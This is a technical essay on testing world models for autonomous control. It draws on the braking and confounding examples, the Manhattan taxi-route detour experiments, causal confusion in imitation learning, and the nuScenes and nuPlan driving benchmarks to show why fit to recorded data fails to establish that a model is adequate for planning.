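# Testing world models for autonomous control: held-out interventions, rare hazards, exploitation and independent outcomes

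## What a controller needs from a predictive model, and why recorded data cannot settle it

A world model predicts what will happen next, given a controller's observations and actions. The controller may be the software that steers a car, doses insulin or moves a robot arm. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Some policies react without looking ahead. By contrast, a controller that plans runs the world model forward under several candidate courses of action, scores the predicted results and takes the course with the best score. In model predictive control, a standard form of planning, the controller works out a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes what happened and plans again.

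The idea of a world model is older than the machine learning now used to build most of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, trace it to cognitive science, where theorists proposed that the mind keeps a small-scale model of reality and tests actions in it before taking them. Control engineers wrote such models as equations and chose the variables by hand. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from reward, then replaced the hand-written equations with ones learned from data. The term has since broadened, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count at least six kinds of object now called world models, including generators of future video and engines that produce synthetic training data.

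*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates passive predictors, which learn how scenes tend to unfold, from action-conditioned ones, which predict how the environment responds to an action. A planner needs an action-conditioned model. But a model can accept an action as input and still get its effect badly wrong, even if it scores perfectly on recorded data.

### Prediction and intervention

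A model trained on recordings of human drivers can predict what usually follows a given stretch of road and traffic. This is an observational prediction, written P(outcome | history), where the history is everything the controller has observed and done so far. It holds as long as whoever is driving chooses actions the way the recorded drivers did.

A planner evaluates departures from what the drivers did, so it needs P(outcome | history, do(action)). The do(...) notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks an intervention, which is an action set from outside regardless of what the driver would have done.

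Many action-conditioned models learn P(outcome | history, action), which describes how things turned out when the driver happened to take that action. This sometimes equals the interventional forecast but often differs from it, and there are some actions the driver never took.

Suppose a driver brakes for every obstacle, and 1% of the recorded encounters still end in a collision. Two engineers each train a world model on the recordings. Model A predicts a 1% chance of collision if the driver brakes and a 90% chance if the driver doesn't. Model B ignores the action and predicts 1% either way.

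Both models fit the recordings equally well. If k of N encounters end in a collision, each model assigns the recordings the probability 0.01^k × 0.99^(N−k), because the driver braked in every encounter. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, however many encounters are recorded. Holding back a tenth of the drives as a test set does not distinguish the models either, since the driver braked in those as well.

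Now let a planner use each model. Braking costs 0.05, for lost time and discomfort, and a collision costs 1.

| | Brake | Do not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: chance of collision | 1% | 90% |
| Model A: expected cost | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Model B: chance of collision | 1% | 1% |
| Model B: expected cost | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.01 |

With model A, the planner brakes. With model B, it compares 0.01 for not braking with 0.06 for braking, and stops braking. If A is the correct model, the car now incurs a loss of 0.90 per encounter, fifteen times the human driver's. The planner's arithmetic is correct, so the error is in model B. That error was harmless while the car only copied the driver, and began to matter when the planner used the model to look for a better action.

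A single trial can distinguish between models A and B, which the recordings cannot do. In the trial, the car drives towards an obstacle on a closed track without braking. Model A gives a collision a probability of 0.90 and model B gives it 0.01, so a collision favours A by 90 to 1. An engineer who began with even odds should then be about 99% confident in A. If the car comes through unharmed, a result to which A gave a probability of 0.10 and B 0.99, the trial favours B by about ten to one.

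The recordings are equally consistent with a driver who prevents a crash nine times out of ten and with one who brakes unnecessarily and loses 0.05 each time. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. A demonstrator always picks the same one of two actions and always earns 1/2. The untried action would earn 1 in one environment and 0 in another, but the recordings from the two are identical. A learner that has only the recordings must fall short of the best policy by at least 1/4 in one of the two environments, and it can limit the shortfall to 1/4 only by tossing a coin between the actions. A learner that copies the demonstrator risks a shortfall of 1/2. A single trial of the untried action brings the shortfall to zero.

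*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence for this. In a test with five hidden rules, it compares random actions with actions chosen to distinguish between the remaining candidate rules. The chosen actions identified the rule in 11.2 steps on average, while the random actions left two of the five rules unresolved. Five rules are a very small sample, but the result is expected, because a trial helps to choose between models only when they predict different outcomes for it.

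### How training produces a model that ignores the action

Model B may look like a straw man. Nobody sets out to build a world model that ignores the action. But training can produce one, and it is easy to see how. When an expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, the state already reveals the action. A predictor can then learn the average over the expert's behaviour,

P(next state | state) = Σ P(next state | state, action) × P(expert takes action | state),

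and lose almost nothing in accuracy by leaving the supplied action out of account.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in models trained on expert runs of four simulated tasks. In one of them, Push-T, an agent has to push a block to a target, so an expert far from the block almost always moves towards the block. The researchers held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others from a fixed set, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. Across the four tasks, it changed less where the expert's goal left little choice of action. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because in some states the action really does matter little and a small change in the prediction can be correct.

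Performance on new goals is more informative. Nam and colleagues took a model trained on Push-T and tested it on Avoid-T, in which the agent has to steer around the block. Every position and movement was familiar from training, but the combinations were unusual. The model did poorly, partly because it had trouble reading the images, since predictors that received the true positions instead coped with Avoid-T. But on tasks that required contact with an object, the prediction error often grew by one to three orders of magnitude, even with the true positions supplied.

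### When recordings do identify the effect of an action

Recorded data can still be useful. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper on robot manipulation, sets out conditions under which P(outcome | history, action) equals P(outcome | history, do(action)). The two most important are that there is no hidden confounding and that the data cover the actions in question.

Confounding occurs when a common cause affects both the recorded action and the outcome, so that their correlation differs from the action's effect. In a variant of the driver example, half of the obstacles are empty cardboard boxes, which the driver recognises and drives through unharmed, and the other half are solid, so he brakes for them. The camera is too coarse to tell them apart. The recordings contain many encounters without braking, none of which ends in a collision, so a model that fits them perfectly predicts a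 0% chance of collision without braking. A car that acts on this prediction will also fail to brake for solid obstacles, and if 90% of those encounters end in a collision, its true risk is 45% per encounter. More recordings of the same driver would only reduce the model's uncertainty about the 0% estimate.

The algebra shows where the error enters. Let u stand for whatever the recording leaves out, here the type of obstacle. Then

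P(outcome | history, do(action)) = Σ P(outcome | history, u, action) × P(u | history),

P(outcome | history, action) = Σ P(outcome | history, u, action) × P(u | history, action),

where both sums run over the possible values of u. The lines differ only in the last factor. They agree if the driver's action carries no information about u beyond what the history already holds. In the example it carries a great deal: half of all obstacles are solid, but none of those that the driver chose to drive through.

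Yang and colleagues insist that missing information is different from confounding. If the driver had also been unable to tell boxes from stones, and had braked some of the time regardless of which was ahead, the recordings would have shown the correct 45%. The model's prediction for each obstacle would still be uncertain, but its average would be right. Bias arises only when someone acted on information that the recording lacks. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in software agents assembled from language-model modules, where hidden factors can influence both the choice of action and its outcome.

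Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions the model will have to make predictions about. The driver who always brakes provides no data on the action that matters. Most real data sets fail less obviously because, as in Avoid-T, each element is common but the combination is rare. Nam and colleagues regard covering every combination as unrealistic for many control problems. What needs covering also depends on the planner. Yu points out that the effects of actions may be identifiable from recordings within the demonstrator's habits, but an optimised policy may then depart from those habits.

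Either condition can also fail while the other holds. Yu gives one construction in which the demonstrator never tries an action, and another in which both actions are common but the demonstrator's choice depends on a coin flip that the learner never sees. In each case, two different environments produce identical recordings.

To deal with confounding, Yang and colleagues list randomised exploration, recording the private information that the demonstrator used, and statistical models that represent the confounder explicitly. These models require assumptions of their own. Randomised exploration is the cleanest remedy, because a randomly chosen action cannot depend on anything hidden, but a car exploring this way would sometimes fail to brake. Much work therefore relies on recordings of competent people, which leave out the actions whose effects we would most like to know.

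Yu and colleagues think that the favourable conditions hold in fully instrumented simulators and in many tabletop robot set-ups, where the log contains all the information the controller had and every command it gave. They think this case is rarer than the recent literature suggests. Robot models are often trained on video of people at work, which contains no robot commands. A separate model has to infer the commands from the images, and its errors enter the training data as if they were recorded commands. The video also omits some of what guided the person, such as the weight of a cup in the hand. Resetting the scene and trying again does not fix this, because the link between the video and the action is still a guess. A claim about what happens under do(action) is then a claim about the whole chain of models, not just the world model.

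### Accurate enough for what?

A controller does not need a model that is right about everything. In the braking example, the planner brakes whenever the model estimates the risk of not braking at more than 6%, the total penalty for braking. If model C estimates this risk at 30% when it is really 90%, the estimate is off by 60 percentage points, but the car still brakes every time. If the true risk for another obstacle is 6.1% and the model estimates 5.9%, an error of only 0.2 percentage points means the car doesn't brake when it should.

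Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove both halves of this in general. An arbitrarily small error in the predicted transitions can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions. A model can also be as wrong as possible about the next state and still give every policy its correct value, provided that the errors concern details on which no reward depends. What counts is the size of the error against the size of the advantage at stake. If a model predicts that a new policy beats the old one by some margin, the real margin is at least

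predicted margin − error in valuing the new policy − error in valuing the old one.

Only a positive result supports the switch. Model B predicts a margin of 0.05 in favour of not braking, and its error in valuing that policy is 0.89. The trouble, of course, is that the recordings give no estimate of the 0.89. (The same paper proves that passive records of failure cannot even separate a bad model from a bad decision rule.)

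A model is adequate if it is accurate enough for a stated use, so adequacy depends on the use as well as the model. Model C is adequate for deciding whether to brake. It is inadequate for an insurer estimating how many crashes to expect from cars with failed brakes, because its estimate would be too low by a factor of three. It is also inadequate for a car whose brakes have failed and which must choose between driving straight on and a swerve that carries a 40% risk. Model C predicts a 30% risk for driving straight on, a third of the true risk, so a controller relying on it would choose the more dangerous option.

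Some uses require more than any interventional forecast can supply. Suppose a new policy lowers the collision rate from 2% to 1%. It may have prevented half of the old collisions and caused none, or prevented all of them and caused half as many new ones. Yang and colleagues show that data on what happened under each action determine the average effect but not how often switching from one action to another causes harm. Someone who has to answer for the newly injured needs to know how often that happens, although a planner that minimises expected loss does not.

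A model's predictive accuracy is often a poor guide to how well a controller performs with it, a problem that reinforcement learning researchers have long called objective mismatch. Yu and colleagues argue that work on video-generating world models has run into this problem again without using the tools that exist for it. In an example from *AnyGoal*, prediction error fell for every family of models on a changed route through a simulated pair of rooms, but planning got worse for the models that worked from images.

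An open-loop test compares a model's predictions with a fixed recording, whereas in a closed-loop test each action changes what the controller observes next. Model B passes every open-loop test against the driver's recordings, but a closed-loop test in a car on a track would reveal its error at the first obstacle. A closed-loop test is also limited by how accurately its environment responds to the controller's actions. If the test runs in the world that model B predicts, the car does not brake, the model predicts no collision, and the policy gets an excellent score.

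Errors also accumulate over the rollouts a planner relies on, which are sequences of predicted steps where each prediction feeds the next. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-step rollout has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. Yu and colleagues report that many world models do well in open-loop tests but much worse in closed-loop ones.

### Four kinds of evidence

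Fit to recordings cannot show that a model is adequate for control, so other evidence is needed. Held-out interventions bear most directly on the braking problem. The tester keeps certain actions, or certain combinations of state and action, out of training and then compares the model's predictions with what happens when someone carries them out. This tests whether the model has learned what actions do or only what usually follows them. Researchers ran a test of this kind when they put detours in front of models trained on taxi routes.

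Rare-hazard tests check whether the model still predicts correctly in situations that ordinary data contain few or no examples of, such as a child running out from behind a van. Average accuracy over ordinary driving is almost no evidence of this, because such moments barely affect the average.

Optimisation pressure means letting a planner or learning algorithm search for whatever scores best in the model, then checking whether the predicted advantage holds in reality. The search tends to settle on behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong, which researchers call model exploitation. The planner with model B did this with only two options, and a real optimiser may have millions.

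Independent outcome measurement records what happened without relying on the tested model, its sensors or its classifications. If a car hits an obstacle that its software failed to notice, and the only collision log comes from that software, the collision will not appear in the log.

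## Taxi routes with detours: testing a model on interventions it never saw

A street map is a good place to test whether a model has learned what actions do, because anyone can look up whether a turn exists and where it leads. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used Manhattan's street map to test transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models. The models followed the design of GPT-2, which was already five years old, so their scores are no guide to current systems, though the tests remain more relevant.

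### Three ways of learning a city

New York's taxi regulator publishes the pickup and dropoff points of taxi rides. Vafa and colleagues placed these points on a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, and computed routes between them. They wrote each route as a string containing the origin, the destination, one compass direction per intersection and an end marker, then trained a transformer to predict the next item in such strings. The transformer is both a predictor and a policy, because it can plan a ride from an origin and a destination by repeatedly adding the most probable direction to the string.

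The researchers built three training sets. The first contained 2.9 million routes, the shortest for each ride. The second contained 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, for which they randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks through the streets. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and test data.

By ordinary standards, the models planned routes well between unfamiliar origin-destination pairs. Every model produced a valid route at least 96% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

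### Checking for a map

The model also did well on two older tests. The next-turn test checks whether the model's top-ranked direction exists at the current intersection. The state probe is a simple classifier that predicts the current intersection from the network's internal activity.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show why the next-turn test is weak. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Legal moves are therefore poor evidence that a program has a model of the board.

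Their own tests rest on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the 1950s. It implies that if two positions in a finite system really differ, some sequence of moves is possible from one and impossible from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss it. The researchers therefore compare whole continuations, and count a model as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%.

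The compression test takes two partial routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. Whatever is drivable after one is drivable after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations for both. The distinction test takes two partial routes that differ in intersection or destination. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are possible after the first route and impossible after the second, and let B′ be the set that the model's own predictions imply. Then

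recall = share of B that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second,

precision = share of B′ that really is possible after the first route and impossible after the second.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe correct | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
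| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The three models score almost the same on the older tests but very differently on the new ones. Even the random-walk model, which distinguishes different positions almost perfectly, fails half of the compression cases by treating one position as two.

The researchers also drew the map that each model's directions imply. They sampled routes for 6,400 rides and had an algorithm fit them to real streets, adding a false street only when a direction left no alternative. The random-walk model's map contains streets labelled "north-west" that run east, and others that would need flyovers.

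Random errors in writing out directions do not explain why the model's map differs from the real Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's map was.

### Forcing a detour

None of this may matter if the taxi still reaches its destination, so the researchers added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal direction, either a random one or the one the model ranked lowest (an "adversarial" detour). They always left a route to the destination. Each detour is an intervention in the sense of do(turn), and the table gives the share of routes that stayed valid.

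| Training routes | Detours | 0% of turns | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest | Adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | Random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | Adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

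The shortest routes average about 41 items, so a 1% chance of a detour per turn diverts roughly a third of the rides, and roughly a third failed. The estimate is crude, with a standard error of five percentage points, but it suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make a ride fail.

A shortest route never contains a wrong turn followed by a recovery, so detours were a held-out intervention for the model trained on shortest routes. Random walks consist mostly of wrong turns and recoveries, so the random-walk model's success is better evidence for the value of coverage than for the model's ability to cope with anything new. That model also had the most data, but quantity alone doesn't explain the result. The noisy set was ten times the size of the shortest-route set, and the model trained on it was about 17 times larger, yet it handled detours no better. Vafa and colleagues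 found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games failed as soon as moves were forced on it, while one trained on synthetic games coped almost perfectly.

### What "held out" can mean

Almost every machine-learning paper reports results on held-out data, but the phrase covers tests of very different severity.

| What is new in the test | Example for a taxi model |
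|---|---|
| The episode | A new pair of origin and destination |
| The pairing of a familiar state with a familiar action | A turn away from the destination at a well-known intersection |
| The kind of intervention | A passenger who changes the destination halfway |
| The mechanism | A one-way street that now runs in the opposite direction |

The difficulty rises because the training data determine less and less of the answer. The habits recorded in the data still hold in new episodes, but a changed mechanism makes part of what the model learned false. The detour experiment belongs in the second row, as do tests that force a recorded car off its path.

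To test new pairings, the tester has to show that the parts are familiar but the combinations are not. In *AnyGoal*, Nam and colleagues did this for eight variants of their four simulated tasks. They checked each position, angle and motor command separately against the training data, and required at least 95% of the test values to fall where training values were reasonably common. They then measured how rare the full combinations were in training. A short proof shows why such pairings expose a model that ignores the action. The model must make the same prediction for every action in a given state, so if two familiar actions lead to different results, it gets at least one wrong.

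Two of the tested models, LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model, share most of their architecture. They differ mainly in that Sensorimotor World Model is also trained to infer which action led from one observation to the next. Both succeeded in 85% of trials at pushing the block (Push-T). When the task was to avoid the block (Avoid-T), LeWorldModel's success rate fell to 27%, while Sensorimotor World Model's stayed at 85%. The extra training objective did not help with every new goal, though. When the goal was to push the block into a different final pose, Sensorimotor World Model succeeded in 32% of trials, against 46% for LeWorldModel.

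### Changing one thing at a time

Action shuffling is a control that needs no new trials. The tester swaps the actions between recorded episodes and checks whether the predictions get worse. If the error barely rises, the model is not using the actions. The control fails when the recordings lack variety. With the driver who always brakes, for example, shuffling only replaces one "brake" with another. *AnyGoal* avoids this by using a fixed set of replacement actions, which for Push-T consisted of small movements in eight directions plus standing still. Either method shows only that a prediction depends on the action, and it may still do so in the wrong way.

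A paired-branch control is stricter. The tester starts two runs from the same state, changes one thing in one of them, and compares the predicted difference with the true one. A simulator can supply the true outcome of both runs. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) describes 2,832 variants for testing video generators this way, each made by deleting, moving or resizing an object, or changing its mass, and rerunning the physics. The changes in mass are especially useful because they leave the first frame unchanged.

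*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators with real images from recordings of driving and of robot arms. Each of its 319 tests gives a generator one image and two descriptions that differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car accelerates gently or as hard as it can. Neither description mentions the result. An AI judge then checks whether the two actions differ as described, the motions diverge as physics requires, the background stays the same and the final states differ in the right direction. The judge agreed with human labels on 82% of decisions, and humans agreed with each other on 84%.

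Grok Imagine, the best of nine generators, averaged 51.7% over these four checks, and the four open-source models averaged 27.8%. HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check on 64% of single videos but only 12% of pairs. Across the models, the final states differed correctly in 40% of pairs when the description varied force or speed, 14% when it varied surface friction and 7% when it varied an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suspect the generators respond to what is visible, since a light cup and a heavy block can look the same in the first image.

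A generator that ignored the change and returned the same video twice would pass the background check and fail the other three, for an average of 25%. The open-source models score close to that. Most failures involved at least one video that was faulty on its own. Cai and colleagues stress pairs in which each video looks fine alone and only the contrast is wrong, but these were less common. Of the 314 cases in which both videos passed every individual check, only 8% had the wrong contrast. A generator may also fail because it misinterprets a sentence about braking, even if it models the physics of brakes correctly. This problem doesn't arise for a controller that sends numerical commands.

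A finer comparison also holds chance fixed. Suppose a current pushes a boat off course, and we ask where it would have gone in the same current with a different rudder angle. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) reports a proof that models trained only on what actually happened cannot answer this on their own, however much data they have. If the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, though, there is a good approximation:

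outcome under the other action ≈ observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken).

The observed outcome already includes the effect of the current. On four simulators, this correction increased the variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining. Checking the answer directly requires a simulator, because nobody can replay a real current.

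### When the rules change

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of changed mechanisms. In its procedure, WorldTest, an agent explores an environment with no goal or reward, can restart it at will, and is then given a task. AutumnBench applies WorldTest to 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each, for a total of 129 tasks. One task is to fill in a hidden part of a scene from six options, and another is to bring about a target arrangement. In the third, a rule of the world changes partway through, and the agent has to identify the moment it changed. A late answer earns partial credit, and an early one earns nothing.

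The researchers tested 517 people and five AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better in every environment and on every type of task. However, the comparison favors people, because the "human" score on each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each AI model had a single attempt. The models are also more than a year old.

People restarted at least once in every environment, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43. After restarting, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. The overlap between their actions before and after was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.19 to 0.36 for the AI models. Restarting and repeating the same moves with one change is a paired-branch experiment done by hand. Warrier and colleagues add that they have not shown that restarting caused the better scores. They also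 saw AI models report observations that contradicted a learned rule and then keep using the rule.

### How many interventions would be enough?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem that appears to imply that behaviour alone can show whether an agent has the right model. Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that does not depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with stated probabilities.

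Suppose an agent is told which intervention is in force and chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions on every variable. Then, for almost all environments, its choices determine the entire causal graph and all the probabilities that affect its reward. If its choices fall short of the optimum by at most a small amount δ, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to δ.

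The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. Say that carrying an umbrella costs 1 and getting wet costs 5, so that it pays to carry one when the chance of rain exceeds 20%. Let r be the natural chance of rain, and let an experimenter force rain with probability p. An optimal agent carries the umbrella when

p + (1 − p) × r > 0.2.

If the agent switches at exactly p = 1/9, then r must be 10%, so we can infer its estimate of the weather from its choices alone.

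A finite test set is less precise. A tester who tries only p = 10% and p = 15% sees no umbrella in the first case and an umbrella in the second, and learns only that r lies between 5.9% and 11.1%. That range may be good enough for this decision, but a larger problem is that the agent's choices may reveal nothing about variables and values the tests never touch. The theorem implies that an agent with a badly wrong causal model will fail under some intervention, but it doesn't identify which one.

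The theorem also covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as taking an umbrella in case it rains. Braking affects whether the car hits the obstacle, so the theorem doesn't cover the braking example or most of control. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar theorem for agents that pursue goals. It also proves that an agent concerned only with its next step can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world, so good behaviour on short tasks is weak evidence of a world model.

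### Is the structure missing, or only unused?

Bad behaviour can also be weak evidence, because a system may contain the right structure and fail for another reason, such as poor perception or a poor planner. The taxi study offers some support for this objection. The probe could identify the current intersection from the shortest-route model in 91% of cases, so the model contained information about location even though its continuations were inconsistent. In *AnyGoal*, Sensorimotor World Model, working from images, succeeded in 73% of trials at moving a cube with a robot arm, while predictors that received the true state succeeded in at most 30%. These predictors did not lack information about the cube, and Nam and colleagues suggest that the true coordinates may have been harder for the planner to search.

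Experiments can sometimes rule out explanations other than a faulty world model. The corrupted taxi routes ruled out random slips. *AnyGoal* rules out perception errors by giving the predictor the true state. One predictor that received it succeeded in 74% of trials at inserting a peg into a slot but only 17% at pulling it out, and its prediction error rose more than fiftyfold. The learned dynamics were clearly at fault there, even if the planner also contributed.

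The objection matters less for control than it seems, because a router that sends a car down a nonexistent street has failed even if a probe could find the correct position inside the network. That failure is reason enough not to use that combination of perception, model and planner where detours occur. Finding the faulty part matters for the repair, since a better planner might be enough if the model is sound. The repaired system then needs the same test again.

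A model with a poor structural score can also do well by the same standard. The random-walk model failed half of the compression tests, yet it completed 97% of its routes when random detours replaced half of its turns. A dispatcher who expects a few road closures could reasonably use it. But about half of its routes failed when the worst possible detours replaced three out of four turns, so it would not suit a dispatcher who expects those conditions.

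## Driving models trained on recordings: what happens when the car leaves the recorded path

Researchers had to force detours on the taxi models, but a self-driving car leaves the recorded path on its own because it never steers exactly as the recorded driver did. Every small difference changes what its cameras show next.

Many driving models are policies that learn by imitation. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, engineers record a human driver and train a network to predict the driver's next action from the car's sensor data. The network makes an observational prediction about the driver rather than the road, and the engineers then use that prediction to control the car.

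### The light on the dashboard

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate what can go wrong with two imagined networks trained on the same drives. One receives a picture of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well, but only the second drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. In the recordings that rule nearly always works, since a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for a while. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it has no cue to start.

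An invented example shows why a test on recordings favours this mistake. Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver switches between braking and not braking 20 times. A network that repeats the driver's previous action is right 98% of the time, which beats a network that bases its decision on the road ahead and is wrong 5% of the time. But if the first network takes over while the car is not braking, it will keep repeating its own previous action and never brake.

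The recordings provide P(driver's action | observation). A policy's own actions affect what it observes, so it needs P(driver's action | do(observation)), which is how the driver would respond if someone else had set the observation. For example, the brake light is on when the driver brakes in the recordings, but switching it on by hand would not make the driver brake.

With causal confusion, extra information makes the policy worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The Pong policy that saw this number predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations better than the policy that didn't, but it scored lower when it played.

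They also cite earlier driving results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where two policies differed only in whether they received the car's past positions.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without past positions | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The collision counts vary a lot between runs, so they are weak evidence on their own, but all three driving measures support the same conclusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for this version of the mistake, in which the policy copies the previous action.

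### Finding the real causes

De Haan and colleagues propose to fix the problem by finding out which inputs the expert responds to. With n inputs there are 2^n possible subsets, or about a billion for the 30 features they extracted from Pong. They train a single network to act on any of these subsets by hiding inputs at random and telling the network which ones are hidden. Then they search for the right subset in one of two ways.

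The first method runs the candidate policies, finds the states where they disagree most, and collects the expert's actions for those states. The second lets a candidate control a whole episode and records its total reward. Each result updates a score for every input, so the search doesn't have to try every subset of inputs. On the two control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to find the true causes. Using the expert's answers also helped on those tasks, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

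The method needs inputs that separate into meaningful features. When the researchers scrambled the features of one control task, performance fell. They tested the method only in simple settings, and testing candidate policies on a real road would mean that some cars braked only when the brake light was on. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, present a method that needs neither an expert to consult nor a reward. They vary the state in which an episode starts and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They also demonstrate their method on simple control tasks.

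### Planning without cameras on nuScenes

In 2023, two papers showed how well a model could score on nuScenes, a leading benchmark, by copying past motion. The data set contains 1,000 driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. In the usual planning test, a model predicts the car's path over the next three seconds, and its error is the average distance from the path the human drove. The test is open-loop, so the car never follows the predicted path.

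Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a small network called AD-MLP that had no camera. Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD, two leading systems that used cameras.

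The command revealed part of the answer, because the benchmark derived it from what the human did over the next three seconds. But the camera systems received it too, and AD-MLP's error was only 0.35 metres without it. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP, their own model, "an impractical toy". Its predicted paths hit other road users slightly more often than VAD's, in 0.19% of samples against 0.14%, a difference of two or three cases. The collision check was unreliable, since it also flagged about 2% of the paths that the human had driven without hitting anything.

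Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past positions given to AD-MLP came from a human driver. They removed these positions and called the result Ego-MLP. They also measured how often predicted paths crossed the edge of the road, which the usual scores did not include. In the table, "Own motion" is the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate. "Yes" means the planner received this information, and "No" means no part of the system received it.

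| Model | Cameras | Own motion | Average error | Paths crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.8% |

When UniAD and VAD, two camera-based driving systems, receive no information about the car's own motion, their average error on nuScenes is higher than that of a rule that never turns or brakes. The rule does well because the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the dataset. Both systems had lower average errors than the rule, at 0.66 metres for UniAD and 0.72 metres for VAD, when they used the car's motion only to build an overhead view of the scene.

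Li and colleagues then changed VAD's inputs one at a time. When they replaced every camera image with a blank one, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images alone and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. Blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras still contributed something, but their contribution barely showed in the average error.

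The paper also gives a small example of optimising for the wrong score. UniAD has an optional last step that shifts its predicted path away from other road users. This step lowered its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of paths that crossed the road edge from 1.7% to 7.8%.

### Good forecasts and bad driving on nuPlan

The nuScenes papers showed that a low error was easy to achieve, but the models in those tests did not control the car. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) both measured planners' error and let them drive in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Its scenarios last 15 seconds, and the planners receive perfect information about the map and the other vehicles.

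The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second forecast matches the human's path. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort while the planner controls the car. It comes in two versions. In one, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements, and in the other, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule from 2000 for following the car in front:

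acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

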